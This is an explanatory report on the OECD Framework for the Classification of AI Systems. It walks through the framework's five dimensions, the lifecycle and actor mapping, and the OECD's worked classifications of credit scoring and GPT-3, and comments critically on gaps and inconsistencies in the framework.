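# The Five Dimensions of the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems

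## What the framework classifies, and how it maps to the AI lifecycle and its actors

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems is a set of 37 questions that governments, regulators and companies can use to describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the setting in which people use it. The questions cover five dimensions. People and Planet and Economic Context concern the system's setting, while Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output concern the system itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum where 38 member countries compare policy experience and look for answers to common problems. An expert group of more than 60 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society developed most of the framework in 2020 and 2021, and the OECD (2022) launched it in February 2022.

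Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic chaired the group. Karine Perset of the OECD led the drafting. They started from the observation that a virtual assistant, a self-driving car and an algorithm that recommends videos to children are all called AI, but their benefits and risks have little in common. A shared way of describing such systems would help governments fill public registers of algorithms, write more detailed catalogues for sectors such as healthcare, and later build tools for risk assessment and incident reporting.

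Use of the framework is voluntary. It is a report that the OECD's committee on digital policy approved in January 2022, not a Decision, which binds OECD governments, or a Recommendation, which is a political commitment without legal force. It does not cover corporate governance, risk mitigation, compliance or enforcement. Answering all 37 questions produces a description of an AI system, but no risk score or list of duties.

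### An application in its setting

The framework classifies applications, meaning particular systems that particular organisations have put to particular uses. In a post announcing the launch, the OECD gave the example of facial recognition, which works well for unlocking a smartphone but can threaten people's rights elsewhere. The answers to the framework's questions about data and model might be nearly the same in both cases, but the answers about who is affected, and whether they can refuse, would differ sharply. Some of the questions also make sense for a generic system not yet tied to a use, but the OECD did not design the framework mainly for such systems.

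A system's classification can also go out of date if the system spreads from one company to a whole sector, takes in new data or gains less expert users. The framework does not cover military uses, although an annex of sample applications mentions defence.

The OECD connected these descriptions to policy using the ten principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Five concern everyone who builds, runs or is otherwise involved with AI: benefit to people and planet (numbered 1.1); human rights, privacy and fairness (1.2); transparency and explainability (1.3); robustness, security and safety (1.4); and accountability (1.5). The other five advise governments on research (2.1), data and computing resources (2.2), regulation (2.3), jobs and skills (2.4) and international cooperation (2.5).

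Most of the framework's questions are followed by a short note, headed "Why does this matter?", that links the question to the relevant principles. For instance, the users' level of training is linked to transparency, safety and accountability. There is no such note for optionality (how far people can avoid, challenge or reverse a system's effects) or for breadth of deployment. The note on affected stakeholders also misnumbers a principle, citing 2.2 for regulation, which is 2.3 in the framework's own list. The framework places its question about traceability under safety (1.4), but the OECD's 2024 revision put traceability under accountability (1.5). It is therefore safer to sort classifications by the principles' names than by their numbers.

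### What counts as an AI system

The framework defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing "recommendations, predictions or other outcomes" for given objectives. The system perceives its environment through data or other input from machines or people, turns those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to work out options. The definition covers systems built on hand-written rules, such as expert systems, as well as machine-learning systems, such as neural networks.

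The OECD's original 2019 text listed an AI system's outputs as "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The expert group deliberately removed "decisions" because it held that an AI system's human creators make the actual decisions, not the system itself. This view concerns responsibility more than how the systems work, since the framework also has a category for systems that act on their own output without human involvement. The OECD's own slides for the launch event, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), still listed decisions among the outputs.

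In November 2023, the OECD's governing council revised the organisation's official definition of an AI system. The current definition describes a machine-based system that uses its input to infer how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", among other outputs, which can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. In a post on the changes, the OECD explained that the word "content" makes clear that the definition includes generative AI, although content is technically a subset of the other outputs. Implicit objectives cover systems like ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.

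The OECD's digital policy committee approved an explanatory memorandum on the new definition in December 2023. The revision changes little for someone filling in the framework, because a chatbot qualifies under either wording. It matters more to lawyers because, as the OECD (2024) noted in a report to its council, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the updated definition, which includes decisions.

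### Five dimensions and 37 criteria

The dimensions follow the parts of the definition:

- People and Planet covers who uses the system, whom it affects, and what it may do to their rights, well-being, environment and work.
- Economic Context covers the sector and business function, how much depends on the system, and how widely an organisation has deployed it.
- Data and Input covers where the data or expert knowledge comes from, who has rights in it, and what condition it is in.
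- AI Model covers the type of model, how developers built it, and how it produces results.
- Task and Output covers what the system does and how far it can act on its results without a human.

The last three dimensions, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output, trace the path from perception through the model to the result. People and Planet and Economic Context describe the system's surroundings and were originally one dimension. The consultation draft of June 2021 (OECD, 2021) had four dimensions, including a single "Context" that covered everything from industrial sector to human rights and had the system's operator as its key actor. The split gave the people affected by a system their own dimension, which also took in the question of whether a system could replace human labour, previously under Task and Output.

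The OECD describes the dimensions inconsistently, as "independent, orthogonal units that affect one another". A system's task, for example, shapes the choice of model and the data the system needs. When a company reuses data it collected for a different purpose, the data may be a poor guide to the new goal. It is safer to treat the dimensions as separate sets of questions about one connected system.

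Each question is a criterion, usually with a fixed list of answers. People and Planet has six, Economic Context six, Data and Input nine, AI Model eleven, and Task and Output five. The OECD prints 13 of the 37 criteria in braces, with the words {where objective and consistent information is available}. These words mean that such information has been hard to find, and that users should answer where they have it. The OECD added the braces where people who tested the framework in a 2021 survey gave inconsistent answers.

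Nine of the 13 criteria in braces are in the Data and Input and AI Model dimensions, where the facts are often technical and sometimes trade secrets. The 2021 draft labelled some criteria "optional" instead of using braces, and the final version also changed which criteria are marked. Effects on well-being and on critical functions are no longer marked, while the potential to displace workers now is.

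The framework has no criterion for generality, meaning a system's ability to perform several tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. The OECD suggests inferring it from three criteria taken together: the scale of the data, how developers supply and maintain the model, and whether the system combines several tasks. All three are in braces, so users have to judge how general a system is from the information they are least likely to have.

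### Phases and actors

Alongside the dimensions, the OECD uses an AI system lifecycle with six phases: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building and using the model, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The phases need not run in order, because teams often go back and repeat them. An operator may retire a system at any point during the operation and monitoring phase.

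The framework links dimensions to lifecycle phases for accountability, because knowing when the work behind an answer takes place makes it easier to tell who did it. The OECD uses "stakeholder" for anyone involved in a system or affected by it, directly or indirectly. An "AI actor" is a stakeholder with an active role in the lifecycle, including an organisation that buys a system to run it. The table gives the OECD's mapping, with a last column for the dimensions that apply before deployment.

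| Dimension | Lifecycle phases | Main actors | Applies "in the lab"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | No single phase | End-users and other stakeholders | No |
| Economic Context | Planning and design; operating and monitoring | System operators | No |
| Data and Input | Collecting and processing data | Data collectors and processors | Yes |
| AI Model | Building and using the model; verifying and validating | Developers and modellers | Yes |
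| Task and Output | Deployment | System integrators | Yes |

The OECD uses "in the lab" for an AI system's conception and development before deployment, and "in the field" for its use and evolution afterwards, when all five dimensions apply. The distinction is useful mainly for timing regulation, because a regulator's checks before release must rely on what is known in the lab, while later supervision can also use what is known from the field.

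The last column does not quite fit the phases, however. Planning and design come before deployment but belong to Economic Context, which the OECD lists only under the field. Task and Output goes with deployment but also applies in the lab, since developers must know the task when they choose a model. "Using" the model is in the same phase as building it, though use mostly happens in production.

The mismatch over planning is the one that could do harm. The OECD says that good work at the specification stage can prevent major public failures later, but a planner can hardly write a good specification without knowing the system's sector and whether an essential service will depend on it. It makes sense to answer the Economic Context questions twice, before release for the intended application and afterwards for the actual one.

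### The roles in a credit-scoring system

The OECD illustrates the roles with a system that helps a bank judge whether a loan applicant is creditworthy. The users are typically bank employees, and the operator is probably the bank's information technology department. Applicants and the regulator that oversees financial stability are affected by the system, even if they never use it.

The remaining roles depend on how the bank obtained the system. If the bank bought a model from a vendor and supplied its own records of past loan payments, the vendor is the developer and the bank is the data collector and processor. Either could be the integrator, who checks that the system works with the bank's older software and complies with regulation. If the bank built everything itself, it fills every professional role in the table.

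The mapping therefore sorts actors by role, not by organisation or profession. One organisation can hold several roles, and experts in the subject at hand, such as lending, appear in the OECD's accounts of planning, data collection, model-building and deployment. If a bad score results from a wrong payment record, an investigator can use the table to trace the error to whoever processed the data, but not to find out whether that was the bank or a contractor, or how the two had divided responsibility.

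The table leaves out data rights holders and auditors because the OECD's summary list omits them. The framework mentions data rights holders only in the body text on Data and Input, and auditors only in a single sentence at the end of AI Model. Both matter to the bank. A loan applicant in the European Union has rights over personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, and so is both an affected stakeholder and a data rights holder. An outside auditor who tests the scores for discrimination is neither the developer nor the user. The OECD says its lists of actors are illustrative, but the word "actor" still fits much of People and Planet poorly, because many of those affected have no active role.

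### Later versions of the lifecycle and the diagram

The framework's six phases simplified the lifecycle in the original 2019 Recommendation, which had four phases and grouped planning, data collection and model-building under the first, "design, data and models". In its 2024 report, the OECD observed that the framework and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both used a flat list, and proposed one for the official text.

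The revised Recommendation of May 2024 lists seven lifecycle phases: plan and design; collect and process data; build models or adapt existing ones to specific tasks; test, evaluate, verify and validate; make available for use or deploy; operate and monitor; and retire or decommission. Adapting existing models fits easily under AI Model, and its inclusion makes clear that a company that tunes another firm's model is doing lifecycle work of its own. The 2022 mapping has no place for retirement as a separate phase. It would fit most naturally with the system operators under Economic Context, who could already retire a system while monitoring it.

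NIST redrew the OECD's diagram for its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build and use AI. *Audience* (2023), a chapter of that guide, keeps People and Planet at the centre, broadens Economic Context to "Application Context", and places testing and evaluation throughout the lifecycle. NIST also separates those who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, and calls this a best practice. This fixes a weakness in the OECD framework, which gives both jobs to "developers and modellers" and so would let a vendor's modellers approve their own credit-scoring model.

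NIST also groups the actors differently. It treats People and Planet actors as a separate audience that informs those who build and run systems. This audience includes trade associations, advocacy groups, standards bodies, end-users and affected communities. But NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes the actors' tasks, also places "users who interpret or incorporate the output of AI systems" among those who operate and monitor, along with evaluators and auditors. A bank employee who reads a credit score is therefore in People and Planet on the OECD's mapping, but can be in Application Context on NIST's. Anyone who names actors in a classification should note which mapping they followed.

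NIST's version may change again. According to the page for its *Executive Summary* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

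## People and Planet, and Economic Context

Someone can apply most of the twelve criteria in these two dimensions without seeing a system's code or data, and people who tested the framework agreed more on these criteria than on the technical ones. Only two, displacement potential and technical maturity, are in braces. The criteria are still harder to apply than they look, because several categories overlap or leave gaps, and one set of examples has quickly become outdated since 2022.

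### Users and the people affected

The OECD defines users as the individuals or groups that use a system for a specific purpose. Impacted stakeholders are those affected by its deployment, whether or not they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash belongs to both groups. A job applicant whose CV is ranked by an employer's software is only an impacted stakeholder, and may not know that the software exists.

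The criterion on users records how competent the typical user is. An amateur has no training. A trained practitioner has had some specific training on the system but is not an AI expert. An AI expert knows how AI works in the application and may be one of its developers. There is also an "other" category. The scale measures training on the system, not professional standing, so a surgeon with no training on a diagnostic tool is an amateur user of it.

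The framework's categories of impacted stakeholders are workers, consumers, businesses, government agencies and regulators, scientists and researchers, and children or other vulnerable or marginalised groups. Several categories can apply to the same system. Identifying them matters for policy because existing law already protects many of these groups.

The OECD's 2021 draft also listed "specific communities" as a stakeholder category, but the final version dropped it. This leaves no obvious category for residents of a neighbourhood where police send extra patrols because of crime-prediction software, unless they count as marginalised. One of the OECD's worked examples still uses the old category. It lists the potential stakeholders of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as "specific communities (e.g. Go players)".

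### Opting out and redress

The criterion on optionality applies to users and impacted stakeholders alike, and has four answers:

- users cannot opt out of the system's output;
- users can opt out of it;
- users can challenge or correct it;
- users can reverse it afterwards.

Opting out keeps a system from affecting a person, while redress deals with a result that already exists. A viewer who switches off video recommendations has opted out. A benefits claimant may be unable to refuse an automated assessment but still be able to appeal against it, which is redress. The four answers therefore don't form a single scale, and both "cannot opt out" and "can challenge or correct" apply to the claimant.

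Correcting a result also does not necessarily reverse its effects. A rejected job applicant might prove that the ranking software misread a date and get the record fixed, but only after the employer has hired someone else.

The OECD counts switching to another system as a way of opting out, but it also considers the consequences of opting out, such as losing access to healthcare or financial services. None of the framework's four possible answers records those consequences, so a patient who can avoid an AI system only by forgoing treatment is classified the same way as a viewer who can switch to another system.

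All four answers also refer to "users", although the definition includes impacted stakeholders. The two groups often have very different choices, so it makes sense to answer the question separately for each. The 2021 draft had only three answers and referred to users who could "override or correct" an output, which suits an employee operating the system. The final version uses "challenge", which better suits someone affected by the output, and adds an option to reverse a result.

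### Rights and well-being

Two criteria use checklists. The one for human rights and democratic values has nine main entries:

- liberty and personal safety;
- bodily, mental and moral integrity;
- free speech, and the right to gather and form groups;
- freedom of belief and conscience;
- the rule of law;
- equality and freedom from discrimination;
- social and economic rights, such as health and education;
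- democratic institutions, including free elections;
- property.

The checklist for well-being, society and the environment covers health, housing, income and wealth, job quality, environmental quality, social connections, civic engagement, education and work-life balance. It also has an item for effects on society as a whole.

Each line has only two possible answers, "outcome-dependent" and "no impact". The first means that the system could affect that right or area of life, for better or worse, but doesn't indicate how likely or severe the effect is. In a note under the rights checklist, the OECD acknowledges that risk assessments would usually add likelihood, impact and mitigation measures. The well-being checklist has a line for "duration of impact", but neither answer fits it.

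In its worked examples, the OECD marked four possible effects on rights for a credit-scoring system and four for creative writing with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Both lists include equality and the rule of law. The number of marks doesn't show how serious the effects are, so comparing the systems by their counts would treat refusing a loan and drafting a short story as equally serious.

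The accompanying text draws finer distinctions. It treats restaurant recommendation systems as low-risk and says they can rely mostly on machines for verification if there are safeguards on combining datasets. Systems that help to sentence criminals, screen job applicants or decide on educational opportunities often need formal transparency about the role of AI and an appeals process. The checklist has no place to record this judgement, so whoever fills in the framework has to make it separately.

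The final framework's checklist has no separate line for privacy, although the 2021 draft had one and the final summary table still gives privacy as an example of a right that a system might affect. Privacy now fits only under "Other", where it is easy to forget.

### Displacement potential

The last criterion of People and Planet concerns a system's potential to take over work that people do. The OECD offers three answers, each with examples:

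- **High:** the system performs tasks with clearly defined processes and outputs, like those of accountants, credit analysts and quality control inspectors.
- **Low:** the tasks require reasoning about novel situations (research), interpersonal skills (teachers and managers), or handling irregular objects in uncontrolled surroundings (cleaners and roofers).
- **None:** people could not perform the tasks with the same accuracy, specificity or scale, as in detecting cyber threats.

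The labels do not predict job losses. The OECD warns that high potential does not mean AI is likely to replace an occupation. Judging that would take a closer look at the technology and the setting. Low potential does not rule out "significant automation of key tasks" either.

The research example is the most visibly out of date. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as how to select training data for a language model. Working under the same conditions, the models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval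 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

The framework places research under low potential because it involves reasoning about novel situations. Designing an experiment and interpreting its result require such reasoning, but in AI research this is no longer a reason to rate their potential as low.

The finding is limited because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, and chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked results. Models do worse at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark covering four areas of computing research, compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with papers by human researchers in the same areas. The agents fell well short, mainly because they were poor at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. Agreement with human researchers' choices is an imperfect measure of good judgement, but the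 result is a reason not to move the whole occupation from "low" to "high".

It is safer to apply the criterion to the task a system performs and to record the date of the rating. A tool that designs machine-learning experiments would now get "high", while one that proposes research topics might still get "low". Neither rating is a forecast of how many researchers a laboratory will employ, because cheaper experiments could also lead it to run more of them.

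The definition of "none" is also awkward, because a system that becomes better than people at work they used to do literally meets it, even though the system has more potential to displace them than before. The question in the framework's summary table avoids this problem because it is about whether the system could automate tasks that people do or used to do. Under that wording, a system that outperforms human researchers at their own work could not be classified as "none".

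The OECD struggled to apply this criterion. Of its four worked examples, only a system for managing a manufacturing plant got a firm rating, "high". The OECD rated AlphaGo Zero "low" but marked the rating as still to be determined. It gave GPT-3 only that mark, even though the same table lists workers among the stakeholders because the model could automate some of their tasks.

### Sector, function and business model

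Economic Context first classifies an AI system by industrial sector, using the 21 sections of the United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC, Revision 4), which run from agriculture (A) to international organisations (U). A standard list lets governments compare AI systems with existing statistics on employment, skills and output. Because the framework excludes military uses, Section O ("Public administration and defence") covers only civilian systems, such as a tax office's fraud detector.

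The 2021 draft linked a system's sector directly to policy priorities. The OECD had asked its AI experts how relevant each of its ten AI principles was to each of 13 sectors. They rated nine principles "very relevant" to health and social work, and four "very relevant" to finance (fairness, transparency, safety and regulation). The final framework omits these ratings, so someone who knows the sector now has to interpret what it means for policy.

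Business function is the part of an organisation's work in which people use the system. The framework lists 14 functions, including human resources, sales, logistics, procurement, accounting, and research and development, and allows others.

Classifying systems by sector alone can hide large differences between them. A retailer might use the same forecasting method to plan next week's deliveries and to predict which job applicants will stay longest. Both systems belong to wholesale and retail trade (G), and the answers about the model could be identical. But a bad delivery forecast makes parcels late, while a bad hiring forecast can shut a whole group of people out of jobs. Within this dimension, the two systems differ only in function, which is logistics for the first and human resources for the second. Function also helps to find similar systems across sectors. A labour inspector who wanted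 to review every hiring tool in a public register would need to search by function, because a search under retail would miss the tools used in other sectors.

The third criterion is the business model. A system can be for-profit (funded by subscriptions, advertising or other means), non-profit, a public service, or "other". The OECD includes this criterion because how an operator makes money can reveal what the system optimises for. For example, the operator of a video service funded by advertising has a reason to maximise viewing time, which the developers might not list among the system's objectives.

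### Two routes to criticality

The OECD calls an activity critical if interrupting it would seriously harm people's health, safety or security; the services on which the economy, society and government depend; or prosperity more broadly. An AI system can qualify by sector or by function. Critical sectors include energy, transport, water, health, digital infrastructure and finance. Critical functions, which can occur in any sector, include running elections, enforcing the law, providing medical care and maintaining supply chains. For example, software that routes a supermarket chain's food deliveries could qualify by function, even though the chain is in none of the listed sectors.

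Whether a system is critical depends on the harm that would follow from a disruption, which is the criterion in the framework's summary table. The sector alone cannot determine this. Taken literally, classifying by sector would make every system in a hospital critical, but the OECD sensibly excludes the administrative software that tracks working time in a hospital or a bank.

A system's use in a critical sector is a reason to look more closely, and a practical way to do so is to ask what would happen if the system stopped for a day. If the time-tracking software failed, staff could write down their hours and enter them later. If the failed system decided which emergency patients doctors see first, people could die. Another useful question is what would happen if the system kept running but gave wrong results. The OECD's wording refers only to interruption and disruption, yet a triage system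 that puts patients in the wrong order without anyone noticing may do more harm than one that visibly breaks down.

The sector where an AI system is used can have legal consequences. When the OECD published the framework, a European Union directive on network security required governments to supervise the cybersecurity of operators in critical sectors in advance. For cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines, it required supervision only after the fact.

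### Breadth and maturity

Breadth of deployment has four levels. A pilot is a trial. Narrow deployment might cover one company or one small region, and broad deployment might cover one sector across several countries. Widespread deployment spans multiple countries and sectors.

The OECD says that breadth relates to the number of people a system affects, but the levels describe how many organisations and places use it. A social media company's ranking algorithm runs in one company, which suggests "narrow", even if hundreds of millions of people see the results. A national tax authority's system is also hard to classify, since a country is not a small region and the system doesn't cross borders. It would have been narrow under the OECD's 2021 draft, which gave one country as an example of that level. Adding an estimate of the number of people affected would solve both problems.

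The framework measures technical maturity using the nine technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre adapted for AI. At levels 1 and 2, researchers have only basic principles or a concept. Level 3 is a proof of concept. At levels 4 to 6, engineers test components and then a prototype, first in the laboratory and later in realistic conditions. Level 7 is a prototype in its real operating environment, level 8 is a complete system that has passed its tests, and level 9 is the final system in use.

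The OECD describes the scale as a rough measure. It separates prototypes from finished products, but it can't be used to distinguish between most systems in routine use because they will all be at level 9. A fully mature system can also treat people unfairly, so a high level does not replace the answers on rights.

### The answers for credit scoring

The OECD applied all twelve criteria to a system that scores loan applicants:

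| Criterion | OECD's answer |
|---|---|
| Users' competency | Amateur (bank employee) |
| Impacted stakeholders | Consumers, the bank |
| Optionality and redress | Not optional; cannot opt out |
| Human rights and democratic values | Possible impact on the rule of law, equality, property, and economic and social rights |
| Well-being, society and environment | Possible impact on health, job quality, the environment, social connections, civic engagement, education and work-life balance |
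| {Displacement potential} | Depends on deployment context |
| Industrial sector | Finance and insurance (K) |
| Business function | Sales, customer service |
| Business model | For profit, other model |
| Critical functions | Yes |
| Breadth of deployment | Broad |
| {Technical maturity} | Level 9 |

The first answer, "amateur", is the oddest, because an amateur by definition has no training, and a bank would normally train its loan staff to use a scoring system and interpret the scores. "Trained practitioner" would fit them better. The difference matters to a regulator because, if "amateur" were accurate, untrained people would be handling decisions about other people's finances. The OECD may have meant only that bank employees are not AI experts, but trained practitioners are not AI experts either.

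"Cannot opt out" describes the applicant's position. The employee's may be quite different, since the framework elsewhere classifies this system as low-autonomy, meaning it acts only if a human agrees. The answer also covers only half of the criterion. It omits whether an applicant can challenge a score or have a refusal reversed, which is probably what a rejected applicant most wants to know.

The well-being answer includes the environment and civic engagement but omits housing, and income and wealth, the two areas where a refused mortgage would do the most obvious damage. The rights answer omits privacy, although the system uses personal data about identified people. The displacement answer is cautious, given that the framework names credit analysts as an example of high displacement potential, though a bank that uses scores to support its analysts would need a different answer from one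 that uses scores to replace them.

The answer "broad" fits poorly with the framework's purpose of describing particular applications. One bank's system is a narrow deployment by the OECD's own definition, so the answer seems to describe credit scoring across the whole industry. The same industry-wide view may explain the "yes" on critical functions. If scoring failed at every bank at once, lending could stop, but a single bank might manage for a few days by having staff assess applications by hand. A bank classifying its own system would probably answer "narrow", and would have to find out how long it could lend without the scores before answering the question about critical functions.

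## Data and Input, and AI Model

The twenty criteria in these two dimensions describe how an AI system produces its results. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model knows who its loan applicants are but may need the vendor's help to describe how the model learned.

### Where the data comes from

Provenance is the origin of a system's data or knowledge. The OECD lists five kinds, and most systems combine several:

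- Expert input is human knowledge in the form of rules or other formal structures, such as a lender's limit on how much people may borrow relative to their income.
- Provided data comes from people or organisations who know they are supplying it, for example in a licence application, a bill payment or a social media post.
- Observed data comes from watching behaviour or surroundings, for example with website tracking, CCTV or a soil sensor.
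- Synthetic data usually comes from computer simulations, such as a simulated car accident.
- Derived data is the result of calculations on other data, such as a credit score or a buyer's age group.

The list extends a 2014 classification of personal data by Abrams, which runs from the data people are most aware of to the data they are least aware of. A loan applicant who fills in a form knows what she has told the bank, but she may know less about what the bank observes. If she accepts cookies on its website, she has agreed to some tracking, but she probably doesn't expect the site to record how many seconds she looks at an image. She may be even less aware of derived data, such as a fraud score, because an organisation can calculate it from existing records without contacting her, and she can't object to a score if she doesn't know it exists.

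This order works only for data about people. The OECD lists synthetic data between observed and derived data, but a simulated accident involves no real person who could be aware of supplying data. People can also know that they are supplying data without knowing how it will eventually be used. Someone who posts a story online has "provided" it, even if they never imagined that a company would train a language model on it.

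### The other data criteria

Humans, automated sensors or both can collect data. Humans are necessary when collection requires judgement, such as when assessing someone's mental state. Sensors include cameras, thermometers and software that keeps logs, such as a bank's system for automatically recording loan payments.

Data can be static (a building's latitude), updated from time to time (flights' estimated arrival times) or real-time (the signal that triggers a burglar alarm). This criterion matters mainly after deployment, when new data can change a system's behaviour in ways nobody foresaw.

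The rights criterion distinguishes proprietary, public and personal data. These categories can overlap. For example, a customer's payment history is both personal data and the bank's proprietary data. "Public" means free of intellectual property and similar rights, so a copyrighted news article isn't public data even if anyone can read it online.

For personal data, the framework takes five states of identifiability from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19441:

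- Identified data points unambiguously to a specific person.
- Pseudonymised data has aliases in place of identifiers, and only whoever assigned the aliases can reasonably reverse them.
- Unlinked pseudonymised data has lost that link for good, so that even the party that removed the identifiers can't reasonably restore them.
- Anonymised data has randomised or generalised values, which give reasonable confidence that nobody can identify a person from it, even by combining it with other data.
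- Aggregated data consists of statistics about enough people to hide each individual.

The framework's summary table mentions only anonymised and pseudonymised data, so someone relying on it could overlook whether the organisation itself can still re-identify people. Even classifying the data correctly doesn't rule out privacy problems, because AI systems can infer personal facts from proxies such as purchases or location.

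The OECD puts the last four data criteria in braces to show that this information is often missing. Structure ranges from unstructured data (free text, images) through semi-structured data (a photo with its time and place) to structured data (database tables). A fourth category, complex structured data, covers rules and knowledge graphs. Format refers to whether the data and its documentation follow an agreed standard, and scale is the size of the dataset.

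Data quality depends on whether the data suits its purpose, represents the relevant population, includes enough cases, has few gaps and contains few errors. It makes sense to check these separately, because a bank's loan records could be accurate and complete but include too few young borrowers to score them fairly.

### Model type and explanation

A symbolic model applies rules and other logical descriptions that people have written. In the OECD's example, experts describe the machines, shifts, skills and transport links of several car engine factories, and the company uses the model to simulate how production should respond to changes in demand. A statistical model, such as a neural network, finds patterns in data. A hybrid model combines the two, such as language software that uses both grammar rules and patterns from large amounts of text.

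The type of AI model affects how well anyone can explain a result. Suppose a symbolic credit model rejects everyone who has missed three payments in a year. A loan officer can point to the rule, and an applicant can show that one of the payments was on time. A neural network might reject the same applicant because of the combined effect of thousands of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a reason the officer could state.

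A model's type is only a rough guide to how explainable it is, though. The framework counts decision trees as machine learning, yet a short decision tree is as easy to read as a written rule. Thousands of interacting rules can be hard to follow, and the OECD links explainability to complexity. The explainability of a hybrid model's result depends largely on which part produced it. If a bank's rules only exclude applicants under 18 and a neural network scores everyone else, a rejected adult can learn very little from the label "hybrid" about whether the bank can explain the refusal.

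### How developers build and maintain a model

The model-building criterion has six possible answers. Developers can write rules, use one of four kinds of machine learning, or combine learning from data with human-encoded knowledge.

In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers, such as past loans marked as repaid or unpaid. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers, and the model relates them by their similarity, for instance by grouping customers with similar spending. Semi-supervised learning uses both kinds of example. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself. Developers of self-driving cars often combine approaches, writing traffic law into rules and training the vision system on labelled images.

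Some machine-learning models keep changing after release. A robot arm that gets better at picking up cups with practice evolves through active interaction, because its own movements produce the data it learns from. A model that adjusts to a stream of share prices evolves through passive interaction, because it can't affect the prices. Other models don't evolve in operation. The difference matters to regulators because the results of pre-release tests may no longer apply to an evolving model a year later.

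A model can be trained centrally, with all the data in one place, or by federated training. In federated training, two hospitals could build a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each would train the model on its own records and send back only a summary of the resulting changes. This protects privacy and spreads the computing work, but it can cause delays.

The criterion on development and maintenance has three answers, which the OECD links to responsibility for managing risk:

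- A universal model is a single pre-trained model that a developer offers to many customers. The developer is generally best placed to manage most of the risks.
- A customisable model is one that other organisations can adapt or retrain, for example with their own data. Many of the main responsibilities then probably shift to whoever adapts it.
- A tailored model is one that a developer trains for a particular customer on that customer's data. Most responsibilities stay with the developer.

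The three categories come from a 2021 publication by BSA, a software industry association. They describe who can probably manage a risk, but they create no legal duties. The reasoning is weakest for universal models with many uses. The developer of a language model can test it for common faults, but the company that turns it into a medical chatbot knows much more about the patients who will rely on it. The OECD's worked examples don't help, because the answer in all four is "context-dependent".

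The remaining criteria of AI Model are:

- Information availability: detailed, some or no information about the model.
- {Licensing rights}: open-source or proprietary, with management by the organisation itself or a third party.
- {Discriminative or generative}: whether the model predicts labels, such as "will repay", or produces new material, such as text. Some models do both.
- {Single or multiple models}: one model or several working together, which often improves accuracy but lets errors spread from one to the next.
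- {Deterministic or probabilistic}: whether random variation can affect the outcome.
- Transparency and explainability: whether people know that they are dealing with AI, and can understand and challenge its results.

### The answers for credit scoring

The OECD applied both dimensions to credit scoring and to creative writing with GPT-3:

| Criterion | Credit scoring | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and collection | Humans and sensors | Humans and sensors |
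| Provenance | Expert, provided, observed, derived | Observed, derived |
| Dynamic nature | Static, periodically updated and real-time | Periodically updated |
| Rights in the data | Personal, proprietary | Public, proprietary |
| Identifiability | Identified | Not applicable |
| {Structure} | Structured | Unstructured |
| {Format} | Standardised | Non-standardised |
| {Scale} | Small or medium | Very large |
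| {Quality and appropriateness} | Appropriate, quality unknown | Appropriate, representative but noisy |
| Information availability | Yes | Yes |
| Model type | Hybrid | Statistical |
| {Licensing rights} | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| {Discriminative or generative} | Discriminative | Generative |
| {Single or multiple models} | "Yes" | One |
| Model-building | Data plus human-encoded knowledge | Data plus human-encoded knowledge |
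| Evolution in the field | Passive interaction | Passive interaction |
| Central or federated | Central | Central |
| {Development and maintenance} | Context-dependent | Context-dependent |
| {Deterministic or probabilistic} | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Transparency and explainability | Context-dependent | Context-dependent |

The credit-scoring system uses data and input from four sources. Experts supply the rules, applicants provide personal information, the system observes their payments, and it also uses derived data such as existing credit ratings. An applicant can check the form she filled in and may remember her payments, but she would need help to find an error in a rating that another company calculated. Listing these sources doesn't show how much each contributes to the score, which she would need to know to decide what to check first.

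The OECD also classifies payments inconsistently. Its definition of provided data includes bills paid, but here it classifies payment history as observed data. Both classifications are defensible, since a borrower knows that she is paying but may not know that a scoring system tracks the pattern of her payments.

"Passive interaction" is doubtful too. It fits a model that can't affect the data it receives, but a bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants one. If the model is trained on the bank's own loans, the bank's refusals affect the training data. A group that the model wrongly scores as risky will get few loans, and so have few chances to show that the score is wrong. A regulator who relied on the OECD's answer could overlook this.

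### Testing the answers for GPT-3

"Very large" means at least an exabyte, which is a billion gigabytes. The largest source of GPT-3's training text was Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that this source contained 45 terabytes of compressed text before filtering and 570 gigabytes afterwards. An exabyte is about 22,000 times the unfiltered amount and 1.75 million times the filtered amount. GPT-3's other sources added far too little text to make up the difference.

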